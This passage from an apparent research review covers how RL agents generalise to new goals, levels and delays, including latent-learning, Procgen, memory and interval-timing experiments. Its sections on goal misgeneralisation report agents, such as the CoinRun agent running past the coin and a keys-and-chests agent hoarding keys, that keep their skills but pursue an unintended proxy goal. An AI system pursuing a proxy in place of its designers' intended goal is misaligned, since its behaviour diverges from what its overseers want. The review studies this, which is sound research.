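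The advantage shrank in two simulations of a robot arm. In RoboDesk, where only the reward was new, exploring with a model made later learning faster but did not improve the final result over training from scratch. In Meta-World, the later tasks also introduced new objects. There the model-based agent was slightly ahead of an agent trained from scratch for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames, and model-free exploration made later learning worse than no exploration. Walker and colleagues suggest that knowing how the arm moves was not enough when the objects were unfamiliar.

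All these agents practised with the new reward, so the results measure how fast they learned, not what they could do at the first attempt. Walker and colleagues chose to allow this practice because an agent that has to act without further training would fail completely if any important part of its network were reset. Meinert and colleagues' doubt about revising outdated knowledge also applies to experiments with a separate reward-free stage, if the environment's rules stay fixed afterwards.

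### Goals beyond a door that nobody used

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on new goals without letting them practice. The agents learned from recorded movements without rewards. One agent, PLDM, learned to predict the effect of each action and then searched for actions that would bring it close to the goal. The other five used model-free methods.

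In one test, a wall with a single door divided the environment into two rooms, and the agent had to reach a point in the other room. When the recordings included plenty of good journeys, PLDM reached the goal 79.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the six. After the researchers removed every recording in which the agent went through the door, PLDM's rate fell to 34.4%, and the rates of four model-free agents fell to between 8.4% and 26.3%. But HILP, the remaining model-free agent, succeeded every time. It had learned an internal map on which distance reflects the number of steps between two places, along with a policy for moving in any direction on that map.

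Reaching a goal by a route that nobody demonstrated therefore does not prove that an agent plans. But when Sobal and colleagues trained the agents in a few mazes and tested them in mazes with other layouts, only PLDM could do the task. Changing the layout revealed a difference between agents that changing only the goal did not, as shutting the door did in the lamp maze.

### Practising goals in imagination

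An agent can also prepare for new goals during training. Suppose an agent in the lamp maze passes within two steps of a key on its way to the lamp. Hindsight experience replay would let it treat any place it reached as if that had been the goal, but it never reached the key. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2025) introduces Multitask Preplay, which returns to the recorded moment near the key, uses a world model to simulate fetching it, and stores the resulting values. If the experimenter later sends the agent to the key, those values can guide it there without any planning.

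Carvalho and colleagues tested whether people do something similar, with 100 participants in each experiment. In one experiment, participants learned routes to objects in a maze, knowing which other object they would later have to fetch. Before that test, the researchers opened a shortcut that took 55 steps, compared with 61 for the familiar route. Participants reused the familiar route on about 63% of trials, as if they had worked out their path earlier.

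Multitask Preplay reused it 99.5% of the time, while a simple planner that searched for a route at the start of the test reused it 39% of the time. People were closer to the simple planner on this measure. Their response times are stronger evidence for imagined practice. In another experiment, participants made their first move faster from a point on a route they had practised than from an unfamiliar part of the maze, even when nobody had told them in advance which object they would have to fetch. The two starting points were equally far from the goal, and participants had never travelled to it from either. But people may just find their bearings faster in a familiar place, and Carvalho and colleagues describe their evidence for imagined practice as indirect.

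They also tested artificial agents in 10,000 new worlds in Craftax, a more complex relative of Crafter. Agents trained with Multitask Preplay, which practised individual subgoals such as mining a diamond, did better than model-free agents and better than Dyna agents, which used simulated experience only to practise the game's overall task. With 512 training worlds, each agent had only about 2,000 real steps per world.

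Dyna and Multitask Preplay both had a perfect world model and the same amount of simulation, so a better model cannot explain the difference. The difference came from which goals the agents practised and how they learned from that practice. The benefit fell when the researchers removed the regular patterns in which subgoals occurred together. Every agent also received a list of the subgoals available at each moment, which an agent outside a game would have to work out for itself.

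In the Craftax experiment, the subgoals earned rewards during training and only the worlds were new, so it is not strictly a latent-goal test. In the mazes, the test goals were new to the agent's real experience, but Multitask Preplay had already practised them in simulation. A designer testing for latent learning needs to know whether an agent has had such practice, because if it has, it may simply be following stored values.

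### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

An agent may fail a latent-goal test because it never stored the object's location, or because it stored the location but cannot use it to choose a route. The codebook experiment is a clear case of the second failure. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) gives another example, from a language model playing text games. The model scored about 57% when it chose actions by majority vote. It scored 61.7% when it instead predicted the result of each possible action and a trained critic rated those results, even though the model had not been trained to predict results. The model evidently had information about the consequences of its actions that its ordinary choices did not reflect, although the critic's ratings also contributed to the improvement.

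The maze results are harder to interpret. Lampinen and colleagues trained the reward-based agents to reconstruct what they saw, so these agents could not completely ignore the latent objects, but they could reconstruct their present view without remembering it in later episodes. The imitation agents had more reason to store each maze's contents, since they knew which maze they were in and had to predict what they would see next. The benefit of retrieval does not show whether either version had stored the objects' locations, because a past episode could supply a missing location or help the agent use one it had stored.

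An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by testing memory directly. The test would place the agent outside a room containing a latent object and check whether the agent predicts the object before seeing it. If the agent predicts it correctly but cannot find its way there when asked, it has the knowledge but isn't using it. If it predicts the wrong object, it probably never stored the location. The theorem on general agents doesn't help here, because it applies only to agents that are already competent at the goals in question.

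An agent that passes may have planned a route or followed values it learned from imagined practice. Experimenters can distinguish these by shutting a door on the way to the latent goal, provided the agent cannot practise again, even in imagination, after it finds the door shut.

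## How the choice of training tasks changes what agents learn

In the latent-goal experiments, the number of training mazes affected how well agents could use past experience. Other researchers have varied where the reward is placed, the order of goals, how often a route is open and how predictable a game is. Their results show that these choices strongly affect which goal an agent pursues, but provide less evidence about whether the agent plans how to reach it.

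### More levels of the same game

OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 games, in 2019, when researchers were finding that agents trained with too little variety tend to memorise sequences of actions. The generalisation gap on these games became the field's usual measure of how well agents cope with new levels.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that the generalization gap means little unless researchers also report what random play earns on the same levels. Keshari trained agents on eight ProcGen games for a small budget of 8 million steps, then continued to 25 million on three of them. In Heist, a maze game about collecting keys, the agents earned 2.88 on new levels after 8 million steps, no better than the 3.15 that random play earned. Longer training raised their return on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but didn't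 improve their return on new levels.

The score also depends on how the tester turns a policy into actions. These networks give each action a probability, and the tester can either draw an action at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same agents scored 5.93 on new levels with random draws and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent without randomness may repeat a failing move forever, though the experiments did not isolate the cause. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action did better. Keshari checked twelve published Procgen codebases, and the eleven that test on new levels all draw actions at random for this type of agent, nine of them without an explicit choice in the evaluation code. An agent's score may therefore depend partly on lucky moves, which matters if the test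 is meant to reveal planning.

*Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained each agent on a single level of a small grid world and tested it on 1,000 others. It used only one training level to get a wide range of scores, including zero, because agents trained on several levels would have scored closer to the average.

Generated tasks now range from grid worlds to physics simulations and three-dimensional worlds, according to *DiscoGen* (2026). Researchers also study which of the many possible levels to train on. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a method that selects training terrains for a simulated two-legged walker. Agents trained with this method solved a larger share of 1,000 random new terrains than agents trained with competing methods.

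The order of the levels can matter as much as their number. *AMaze* (Godin-Dubois, Miras and Kononova, 2024) compared three ways to use the same 3 million training steps in mazes where signs point the way and some of the signs mislead. Some agents trained on a hard maze from the start. Others began in mazes without junctions and moved to the hard one over ten stages. For the rest, a person chose new mazes at each stage and picked which of three copies of the agent to continue with. Agents trained gradually or with human guidance coped better with unfamiliar mazes than those trained on the hard maze from the start. The median gains were 50% to 100%, depending on the measure and the learning algorithm.

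These agents saw only the cell they stood in and the direction they had come from, so they could not have been following a map of the maze. They learned a better rule for responding to signs and walls, and that rule carried over to new mazes. Agents can therefore score better on new levels without any planning.

### When several goals explain the reward

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed training agents on tasks where several simple goals would explain the reward equally well, then changing the environment so that those goals require different actions. In one of his examples, an agent learns to reach the end of a maze, where there is a green arrow. The tester then puts it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. If the agent goes efficiently to the arrow or to the end, its skill has carried over, and its destination shows which goal it learned. Wandering aimlessly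 would mean that the skill has not carried over.

Hubinger expected agents to favour goals that are easier to achieve or simpler to recognise in what they observe. But an agent learning an unintended goal could be a trivial result, because the reward does not favour the intended goal if the two are exactly equivalent throughout training. Hubinger therefore wanted an environment natural enough to have such goals without the designer adding them.

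The same year, Matthew Barnett suggested a maze with keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Keys are scarce in training and plentiful in the test, so an agent that has learned to collect keys for their own sake will pick up more than it can use.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built versions of these tests from Procgen games.

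| Game | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Agent usually runs past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Agent goes to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line in a random place | Yellow gem and red line | Agent goes to the gem 89% of the time |
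| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Agent collects every key before opening the last chest |

The CoinRun agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies competently, so it had kept its skills but was using them to pursue the wrong goal. Its training levels varied in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end. Heading for the end of the level therefore earned the same reward as heading for the coin, however many levels the agent trained on.

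"Run to the right" and "reach the end wall" had always led to the same place, so Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable to find out which proxy the agent had learned. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got there, which supports "run to the right". However, the same network also estimates the value of each situation, and that estimate was highest just before the wall. It did not clearly change when a coin was in view. Inferring the agent's goal from its value estimates would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about its behaviour.

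The keys-and-chests result has more than one explanation too. When keys are scarce, nearly every key leads to a reward, so the agent learns to assign a high value to picking one up. If it relies on that stored value, it will keep collecting keys even when it has more than it needs. An agent that planned to maximize its reward would leave the surplus keys alone, because they earn nothing and collecting them delays opening the remaining chests. But an agent could also collect surplus keys by planning efficient routes with keys as its goal. The test therefore shows that the agent pursues something other than the reward, but not whether it does so by planning.

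The same limitation applies to a formal measure that Langosco and colleagues tried in a small grid. It compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent was heading for a particular square, or that it was following an arbitrary rule. The measure gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that went to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new start. It can therefore identify a memorised route, but it cannot distinguish planning from a table of stored values for the old goal, because both would produce the same efficient path.

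### Colour, shape and chance

The preference for the yellow gem looked like a general tendency to follow colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They first found a flaw in the original environment. When the program shrank the image for the agent, lines disappeared about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time, so the agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it could not see the line.

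In the corrected version of the experiment, most of the 100 agents trained to find a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When a green line replaced the red one, some agents preferred the gem and others preferred the line. All the agents had the same training procedure and differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

This is partly because computers store yellow in both the red and green channels of an image, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either. On a black background, agents trained on yellow lines split roughly evenly when offered a red line and a green one, although many had no strong preference. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trains a single agent can't tell whether its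 behaviour comes from the training tasks or from the random seed.

### How much variation is enough

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much less common, and larger shares reduced it further. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often in the test than an agent that could not see coins would have, so they had not ignored it completely.

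In the cheese maze, the researchers instead widened the region in the top right where the cheese could appear. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. When the cheese is only a few squares from the corner, an agent that heads for the corner loses little reward, so these levels give it little reason to learn the intended goal. A few levels in which the proxy fails badly may therefore teach an agent more than many in which it fails slightly. However, these experiments used different games and did not test that directly.

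*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that going to the corner is the best policy except in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each exception, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.02 and training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best return, the trained agent may still ignore the cheese. If going to the corner then loses more than C in a share β of the levels the agent meets after training, its average loss exceeds βC.

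This proves only that goal misgeneralisation can survive training, so it is compatible with the improvement that 2% of levels produced in CoinRun. The goal an agent learns also depends on what its network learns easily.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose instead to choose levels by the agent's regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return. A second program searches for levels where this gap is largest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is high wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so training includes many more of these once-rare levels. They prove that an agent whose regret is at most ε on the worst selection of levels is also within ε of the best return on any other selection. In their grid worlds, agents trained on levels drawn at random showed goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods reduced it but did not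 always eliminate it.

The guarantee assumes that the designer can generate the exceptional levels and that the reward is correct in them. It also covers only levels that the generator can produce. If no training maze has a door that shuts, low regret on every training maze does not guarantee that the agent will find a detour when a door shuts.

### Goals that persist from earlier training

The agents described so far each had one goal throughout training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one goal and then another to see what remained of the first.

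Their agents saw the whole of an 8×8 maze as an image, with a new maze in every episode. The goal was an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. The researchers trained 12 agents for 3 million steps, each on a different object. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second goal for another 3 million steps, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Another 190 agents also saw an object that gave no reward during training, bringing the total to 298.

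The researchers put two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The test added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Neither object earned a reward, and training had not required agents to choose consistently between them.

The agents' choices were nevertheless mostly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This figure measures how well an agent's choices predict its other choices, not whether anyone could have predicted them from the training.

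Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of what the yellow gem had suggested. Of all the features, the cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had appeared in the second stage of training. When an agent was trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had less need to learn the shape.

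Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. Training scores can hide this effect in agents. Some agents' performance did not drop when the goal changed, because the new goal had a feature they were already pursuing.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also developed a method, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from its list of training goals. It assumes that an agent's choices depend on a value for each feature, and that an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The predicted probability p of reaching a lone object is

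p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The method then simulates training by changing the feature values in small steps to increase

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The term h(p) is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, and τ sets how much it counts. The term reflects that real agents do not become perfect at reaching their goals. Differentiating J with respect to p gives 1 − τv, so the simulated training stops when the goal's value v reaches 1/τ. The researchers fitted τ as 0.698, which gives the goal a value of about 1.4 and the agent a success rate of about 81%.

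A simplified version shows how this produces the effects above. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero, and that training shares any increase equally between the goal's colour and its shape. The values after training are then:

| Training goals | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
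| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

In the third row, the first stage leaves red with a value of 0.7, so the red cross needs only another 0.7 to reach 1.4, and red and the cross each gain 0.35. Reversing the order of the goals swaps the values of the two shapes. In the second row, the goals share no feature, so their order makes no difference. Brown and Young found the same pattern in the real agents, with strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

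The full method also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties, or 79.0% when counting only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. A version that used only the last training stage got 77.3% and 71.7%, so earlier stages matter. A version that used all the stages but ignored their order got 87.1% and 78.6%, which suggests that order matters much less overall than which goals the agent has had.

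These percentages come from the same agents the researchers used to fit the method, but its predictions were almost as good for training histories they held out. When they fitted it only to agents with one goal, it also predicted the choices of agents with two goals fairly well.

The experiment has two main weaknesses. The researchers trained only one agent for each training history, and the experiments on yellow lines showed how much results can vary with the seed alone. Averaging over many histories reduces this problem for the general patterns but not for any single agent. They also used only one learning algorithm and one kind of network, and networks of that kind are known to favour shape.

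The predictions are about what an agent heads for, not how it gets there. A planner with these preferences could make the same choices as a network that has learned to steer towards crosses and around walls.

### How often a shortcut is open

Routes, like goals, can be rare in training. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents to reach an invisible target at the end of a corridor. A pink wall usually blocked a shortcut into the corridor. In each episode the wall was absent with probability p, which was fixed throughout each agent's training. The agents had memory and could see the distance and colour of the walls ahead of them.

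All the agents quickly learned the best route for episodes with the shortcut closed. When it was open, agents trained at p = 0.1 used it about half the time by the end of training, while those trained at p = 0.3 or more used it nearly every time. An agent can therefore perform perfectly on the common version of a task and still miss an easy improvement in the rare one. The researchers acknowledge that more training might have removed the difference.

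Psychologists treat people's use of shortcuts as a sign of map-like knowledge. That interpretation is weaker here because every agent had encountered the open shortcut in training and could have learned a separate response to it. The pink wall was also the main landmark, so raising p made the shortcut more common but also made the landmark rarer. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of these two changes.

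The researchers also looked at how strongly individual units in the network responded to the landmark. At first, the response was stronger in agents that saw the landmark more often. Later, it was strongest in agents that had learned to use the landmark to find their way, regardless of how often they saw it.

### Training without noise

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found that agents can do better in an unpredictable test environment if they train in a more predictable one rather than an equally unpredictable one. They named the effect after a tennis player who learns the basics indoors, away from the wind.

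"The Indoor-Training Effect" used 60 variants of PacMan, Pong and Breakout. Some variants added small random amounts to the probabilities of what happens next, so that a ghost might appear where no legal move could have taken it. Others changed the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle. Some agents trained on the noisy game and others on the original, and both groups were tested on the noisy game. In several variants, the agents trained without noise did better.

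Training without noise worked well when agents trained with and without noise had tried mostly the same actions in the same states. It worked badly when noisy training led to many situations that agents trained without noise had never met. This relationship between shared exploration and performance was moderate in PacMan and weaker in Pong.

Noise had the opposite effect in the earlier study of cursor movement, where unreliable keys helped people who had practised a single route reach new targets. The game agents may have had less to gain from noise because they already explored by making random moves and their goal stayed the same.

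The main experiments used learners that stored values in a table and had no model of the game. Their better performance under changed conditions must therefore have come from better stored values, a clear case of transfer without planning.

### A model or a broader set of habits?

There are good reasons to expect varied training to produce a model of the world. For example, an agent without one would need many separate habits, and varied practice benefits people moving a cursor. Liu and Borisyuk also report that activity across their agents' networks reflected the route an agent was taking as well as its present position. We would expect this of an agent with a plan, but these agents had a memory, so the activity could partly reflect where they had come from.

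Other evidence suggests that variety in training can produce a flexible mixture of habits. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent with the cheese placed anywhere in a 5×5 region at the top right. Peli Grietzer analysed this agent's behaviour in 5,239 new mazes where it had to choose at some point between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. A formula based on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the more common outcome.

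One factor was the number of steps from the choice point to the cheese. Lengthening that path by editing the walls, without moving the cheese, made the agent less likely to take it, so the agent was sensitive to the layout. But the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner also mattered. A planner that gave each goal a fixed value and discounted for delay would ignore straight-line distance, because it has to walk around the walls. The agent seemed more likely to go for the cheese when the maze resembled those in which it had found cheese before. The statistics were not rigorous, and a more complicated set of goals might also explain the results.

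Most of these studies were not designed to test whether agents plan. Moving the coin, offering two objects or generating new levels can show which goal an agent pursues and whether its skills carry over, but an agent that relies on stored responses to visible features can pass or fail these tests just as a planner can. The shortcut experiment comes closest to testing for planning because it changes a route, and it would be more informative if some agents first encountered the open shortcut during the test.

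A direct experiment would train copies of one agent on task families of different sizes, using the same total number of steps and several seeds for each family, and then give every copy the same shut-door test. If only the copies with broader training found the detour on their first attempt after finding the door shut, variety would have produced model-based behaviour. The training tasks could not include doors that shut, because agents might then pass by habit.

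## Testing memory, timing and look-ahead

Researchers have tested trained agents on tasks much like the memory, timing and look-ahead versions of the lamp maze. Some agents passed by using simpler strategies than the experimenters intended.

### New objects and longer delays

Fortunato, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, built 13 memory tasks for agents that see through a simulated camera. In Change Detection, the agent sees two patterns separated by a delay and reports whether they differ. In What Then Where, it sees one digit, then four digits along the edges of a screen, and later has to look towards the edge where the first digit appeared. In other tasks, it has to find its way back to a goal or spot which object differs between two rooms.

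The test levels use new stimuli, such as colours or digits that never appeared in training, so an agent can't rely on responses to particular images. They also change the scale of the task, which may be the length of the delay, the size of the arena or the number of objects. Training mixes a small scale with a large one. One test uses a scale in between, and the other uses a scale larger than any in training. Both tests use new stimuli, so neither differs from training in scale alone. Still, any drop in performance from training to the intermediate test is mostly due to the new stimuli, and any further drop at the larger scale is due to longer delays and bigger arenas.

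The researchers compared agents with different memory designs. Some used a feedforward network, which has no internal memory, and others used an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps and forgets. Some agents also had a store of snapshots from earlier in the episode, which they searched for moments resembling the present one. Some had extra training in predicting what they would see next. The scores in the table are averaged over all the tasks, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human's score.

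| Design | Training | New stimuli, intermediate scale | New stimuli, larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 34 | 23 | 20 |
| Feedforward with store | 42 | 28 | 27 |
| LSTM | 73 | 40 | 36 |
| LSTM with prediction | 78 | 43 | 38 |
| LSTM with store | 79 | 50 | 46 |
| LSTM with store and prediction | 93 | 56 | 53 |

The best design's score fell by 37 points with new stimuli and by only 4 more at the larger scale. That design had the highest average in all three columns, but results differed greatly between tasks.

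In Change Detection, the plain LSTM scored about 26 in training and a human about 48, so the LSTM was probably guessing between the two answers. Adding the store alone made no difference. Adding both the store and prediction training raised the score to 49, which fell to 42 with new colours and to 43 when the longest delay was nearly twice the longest in training. In What Then Where, the plain LSTM did best, but its score fell from 37 to 25 with new digits and to 18 with longer delays, while humans scored about 50 throughout.

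The store was most useful in a task where the agent learns which way to look for each of a series of images. With the store and prediction training, the LSTM scored 74 out of 75 on the largest version, compared with 32 for the LSTM alone. The image reappears when the agent has to respond, so the agent only has to match it to a snapshot. Success doesn't show that an agent can remember information with nothing in view to prompt it.

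A low score may also have little to do with memory. In one navigation task, the agent must repeatedly return to an invisible goal among buildings. The design that performed best overall scored 31 in training, compared with 17 for humans, but only 2 in the intermediate test, compared with 12 for humans. The goals were always in two quarters of the arena during training and in the other two during the test. The agent may have been able to remember a goal but failed to find it because it had learned to search where the training goals had been.

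### Keeping, replacing and changing a memory

A long task does not always need a long memory. In Repeat First, an agent must keep reporting the first item it saw, for up to 831 steps. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the best policy needs only the last two steps of its history, since the agent can copy its own previous answer.

A high total reward can also hide a failure to remember. Ni and colleagues trained agents on a task in which the agent sees a colour, can collect apples for a while and then has to go to the matching colour. With long delays, transformer agents earned much more reward than LSTM agents, but they did so by collecting more apples. They chose the right colour only about a third of the time, roughly as often as an agent with no long-term memory would. Designers should therefore score the choice that depends on memory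 separately.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) proposes a check that designers can run before they test any new memory design. They compare agents that see more of the environment's state with otherwise similar agents that see less, and the task passes if the gap in score is large. Without such a gap, better memory can't improve the score much. The check does not detect copying, however. Repeat First would probably pass it, because an agent that never saw the first item can only guess.

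Most memory tests only require an agent to keep a piece of information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can also replace it with newer information. Its Endless T-Maze is a chain of corridors, each beginning with a new cue to turn left or right at the end. An agent that keeps only the first cue does well at the first junction and no better than chance afterwards. Recurrent agents replaced old cues more reliably than agents with more elaborate memories, and transformer agents often failed at anything beyond keeping one cue. Ni and colleagues, however, found that transformers were much better than LSTMs at keeping a cue for a long time. The two experiments used different transformers and training methods, but together they suggest that a design can be good at keeping information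 and bad at replacing it.

*ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, added a task in which the agent has to transform what it remembers. The corridor contains tiles called runes. An invert rune reverses the correct turn, so if the cue is "left", the agent should turn right after crossing one invert rune and left after crossing two. The agent can handle this by remembering only the currently correct direction, which takes two memory states. Adding reset runes, which make the original cue correct again, means the agent has to remember both the original cue and the current direction, which takes four states.

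Counting states also gives an upper bound on the score of an agent with too little memory. If K branches are equally likely to be correct and the agent's memory can take M different values, the agent chooses correctly with probability at most M/K. With 16 branches, an agent with no memory is right at most 1/16 of the time, and one with four memory states at most a quarter of the time. A score above the bound shows that the agent distinguishes more than M cases.

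Shchendrigin and colleagues found that three of the older designs they tested did worst on combinations of runes that need at least four states. Their own agent, an LSTM with memory slots that it can overwrite, succeeded at least 99% of the time on all five combinations in the simplest maze. It also kept succeeding in corridors up to three times as long as those in training. The researchers designed both the agent and the mazes, so its advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

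Robotics researchers have built similar tests in which robots handle objects. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) has 32 tabletop tasks covering four categories of memory, and *RoboMemArena* (2026) has 26 tasks that average over 1,000 steps. *RMBench* (2026) tested eight robot policies on nine simulated tasks and found that a memory component helps only when the same information isn't available elsewhere in the system. The main obstacle was recognising when one part of a task was finished, and a designer could easily mistake a failure to do this for a failure of memory.

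### Keeping time without a clock

*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) adapts a timing task that neuroscientists use with people and monkeys. The agent looks at a screen and acts by moving its gaze. A red flash marks the start of an interval and a yellow flash marks the end. The agent must then wait the same amount of time before it looks at a target. Training used ten intervals, from 10 to 100 frames, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds.

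An agent with an LSTM learned this task almost perfectly. It also reproduced intervals between and beyond the ten it had trained on, so it had not just memorised them. Its network counted up and then down, with activity rising steadily between the two flashes and then falling back to its starting level over the same amount of time.

A feedforward agent, which has no internal memory, also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. Its eye movements showed that it tracked time using the position of its gaze, which it could observe. After the red flash, its gaze moved along a fixed path, and at the yellow flash it switched to another path that led to the target. The longer the interval between the flashes, the further its gaze moved along the first path and the further it then had to travel along the second.

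Deverett and colleagues call this strategy autostigmergy, after the way some animals coordinate by leaving traces in their surroundings. Rats may do something similar. In an experiment the researchers cite, rats learned to wait a set time by developing a fixed routine of movements lasting that long.

The feedforward agent did worse on intervals it had not trained on. Its responses were too long for the shortest intervals and too short for the longest, a bias that people and monkeys share. Human-like errors on a timing task are therefore not evidence of an internal clock. To test for one, a designer could return the agent's gaze to the centre of the screen at the yellow flash. This would erase the record of elapsed time in its gaze position but leave an internal count unchanged.

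Even to keep time internally, an agent may need to learn little. When Deverett and colleagues fixed an LSTM's connections at random values and trained only the rest of the agent, the agent learned the task just as well. Activity in a random recurrent network changes over time, and the trained parts could apparently learn to read the time from it.

Other timing tasks limit what the agent can use as a clock. *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) borrows a task in which rats classified intervals as long or short. In a simple version for agents, the only observations are a pulse at each end of the interval, so the agent can't keep time by watching its own position. Classifying an interval is easier than reproducing it, because the agent only needs to know whether a certain amount of time has passed.

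In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025), agents watched a video and had to press a button at regular intervals, such as every fourth frame. Agents could use changes in the picture to track time, so the researchers also trained agents on a blank video. *Chronocooked* (2026) is a benchmark for interval timing.

### Remembering a cue and learning to look for it

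The feedforward agent keeps time through movements that bring no reward until the end of the trial, so it has to learn that early movements led to a later reward. When Deverett and colleagues computed the learning updates from stretches of 10 steps instead of 100, the feedforward agent performed much worse, but the recurrent agent did not.

Working out which earlier action led to a reward is called credit assignment. Researchers often test it together with memory, since both involve long delays. Ni and colleagues separate them with two measures. The memory length of a policy is the number of recent steps that affect its choice. The credit assignment length is the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives. If Gₙ(a) is the expected reward over the next n steps after action a, it is the smallest n for which

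Gₙ(best action) > Gₙ(any worse action)

For a whole task, they use the longest such wait that an optimal policy meets.

Two small mazes show the difference between memory length and credit assignment length. In the passive T-maze, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. It immediately loses a little reward whenever a wrong step puts it behind on the way to the junction. The memory length is the whole episode, but the credit assignment length is 1.

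In the active T-maze, the agent starts one step to the right of the place where it can see the cue. It should step left to see the cue, then walk to the junction. An agent that heads straight for the junction gets no penalty on the way, but it has to guess which way to turn there and earns 0.5 on average instead of 1. The benefit of the first step appears only at the last step, so both lengths equal the length of the episode.

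Transformer agents solved the passive maze even when they had to remember the cue for 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. The transformer agents could clearly remember for that long, and both kinds of agent reached the junction, but they had not learned that looking at the cue was worthwhile. Transformers did help with credit assignment over about 100 steps.

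The same distinction explains a result from Fortunato and colleagues. In one version of their room task, the agent always sees the objects in the first room on its way out. The plain LSTM scored 0.95 in training on this version, where a human scores 1. In another version, the agent has to go and look at the objects, and the LSTM scored 0.46, about the same as guessing. The agent's memory was good enough for the task, but the agent had apparently not learned to collect the information. Putting the cue in the agent's view is therefore a simple way to test memory alone.

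### Why a long delay does not require a model

Stored values can be enough to make an agent step left to look at a cue for a reward 100 steps later, as with the key in the lamp maze. Such an agent seems to be looking ahead, but all the agents that Ni and colleagues trained were model-free.

Suppose a lamp stands at the end of a 250-square corridor. Q-learning passes the lamp's value back one move with each successful run, so some of it reaches the start after about 250 runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value at the start eventually approaches 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, which is more than the value of standing still. The agent then heads for the lamp without predicting the next 250 steps.

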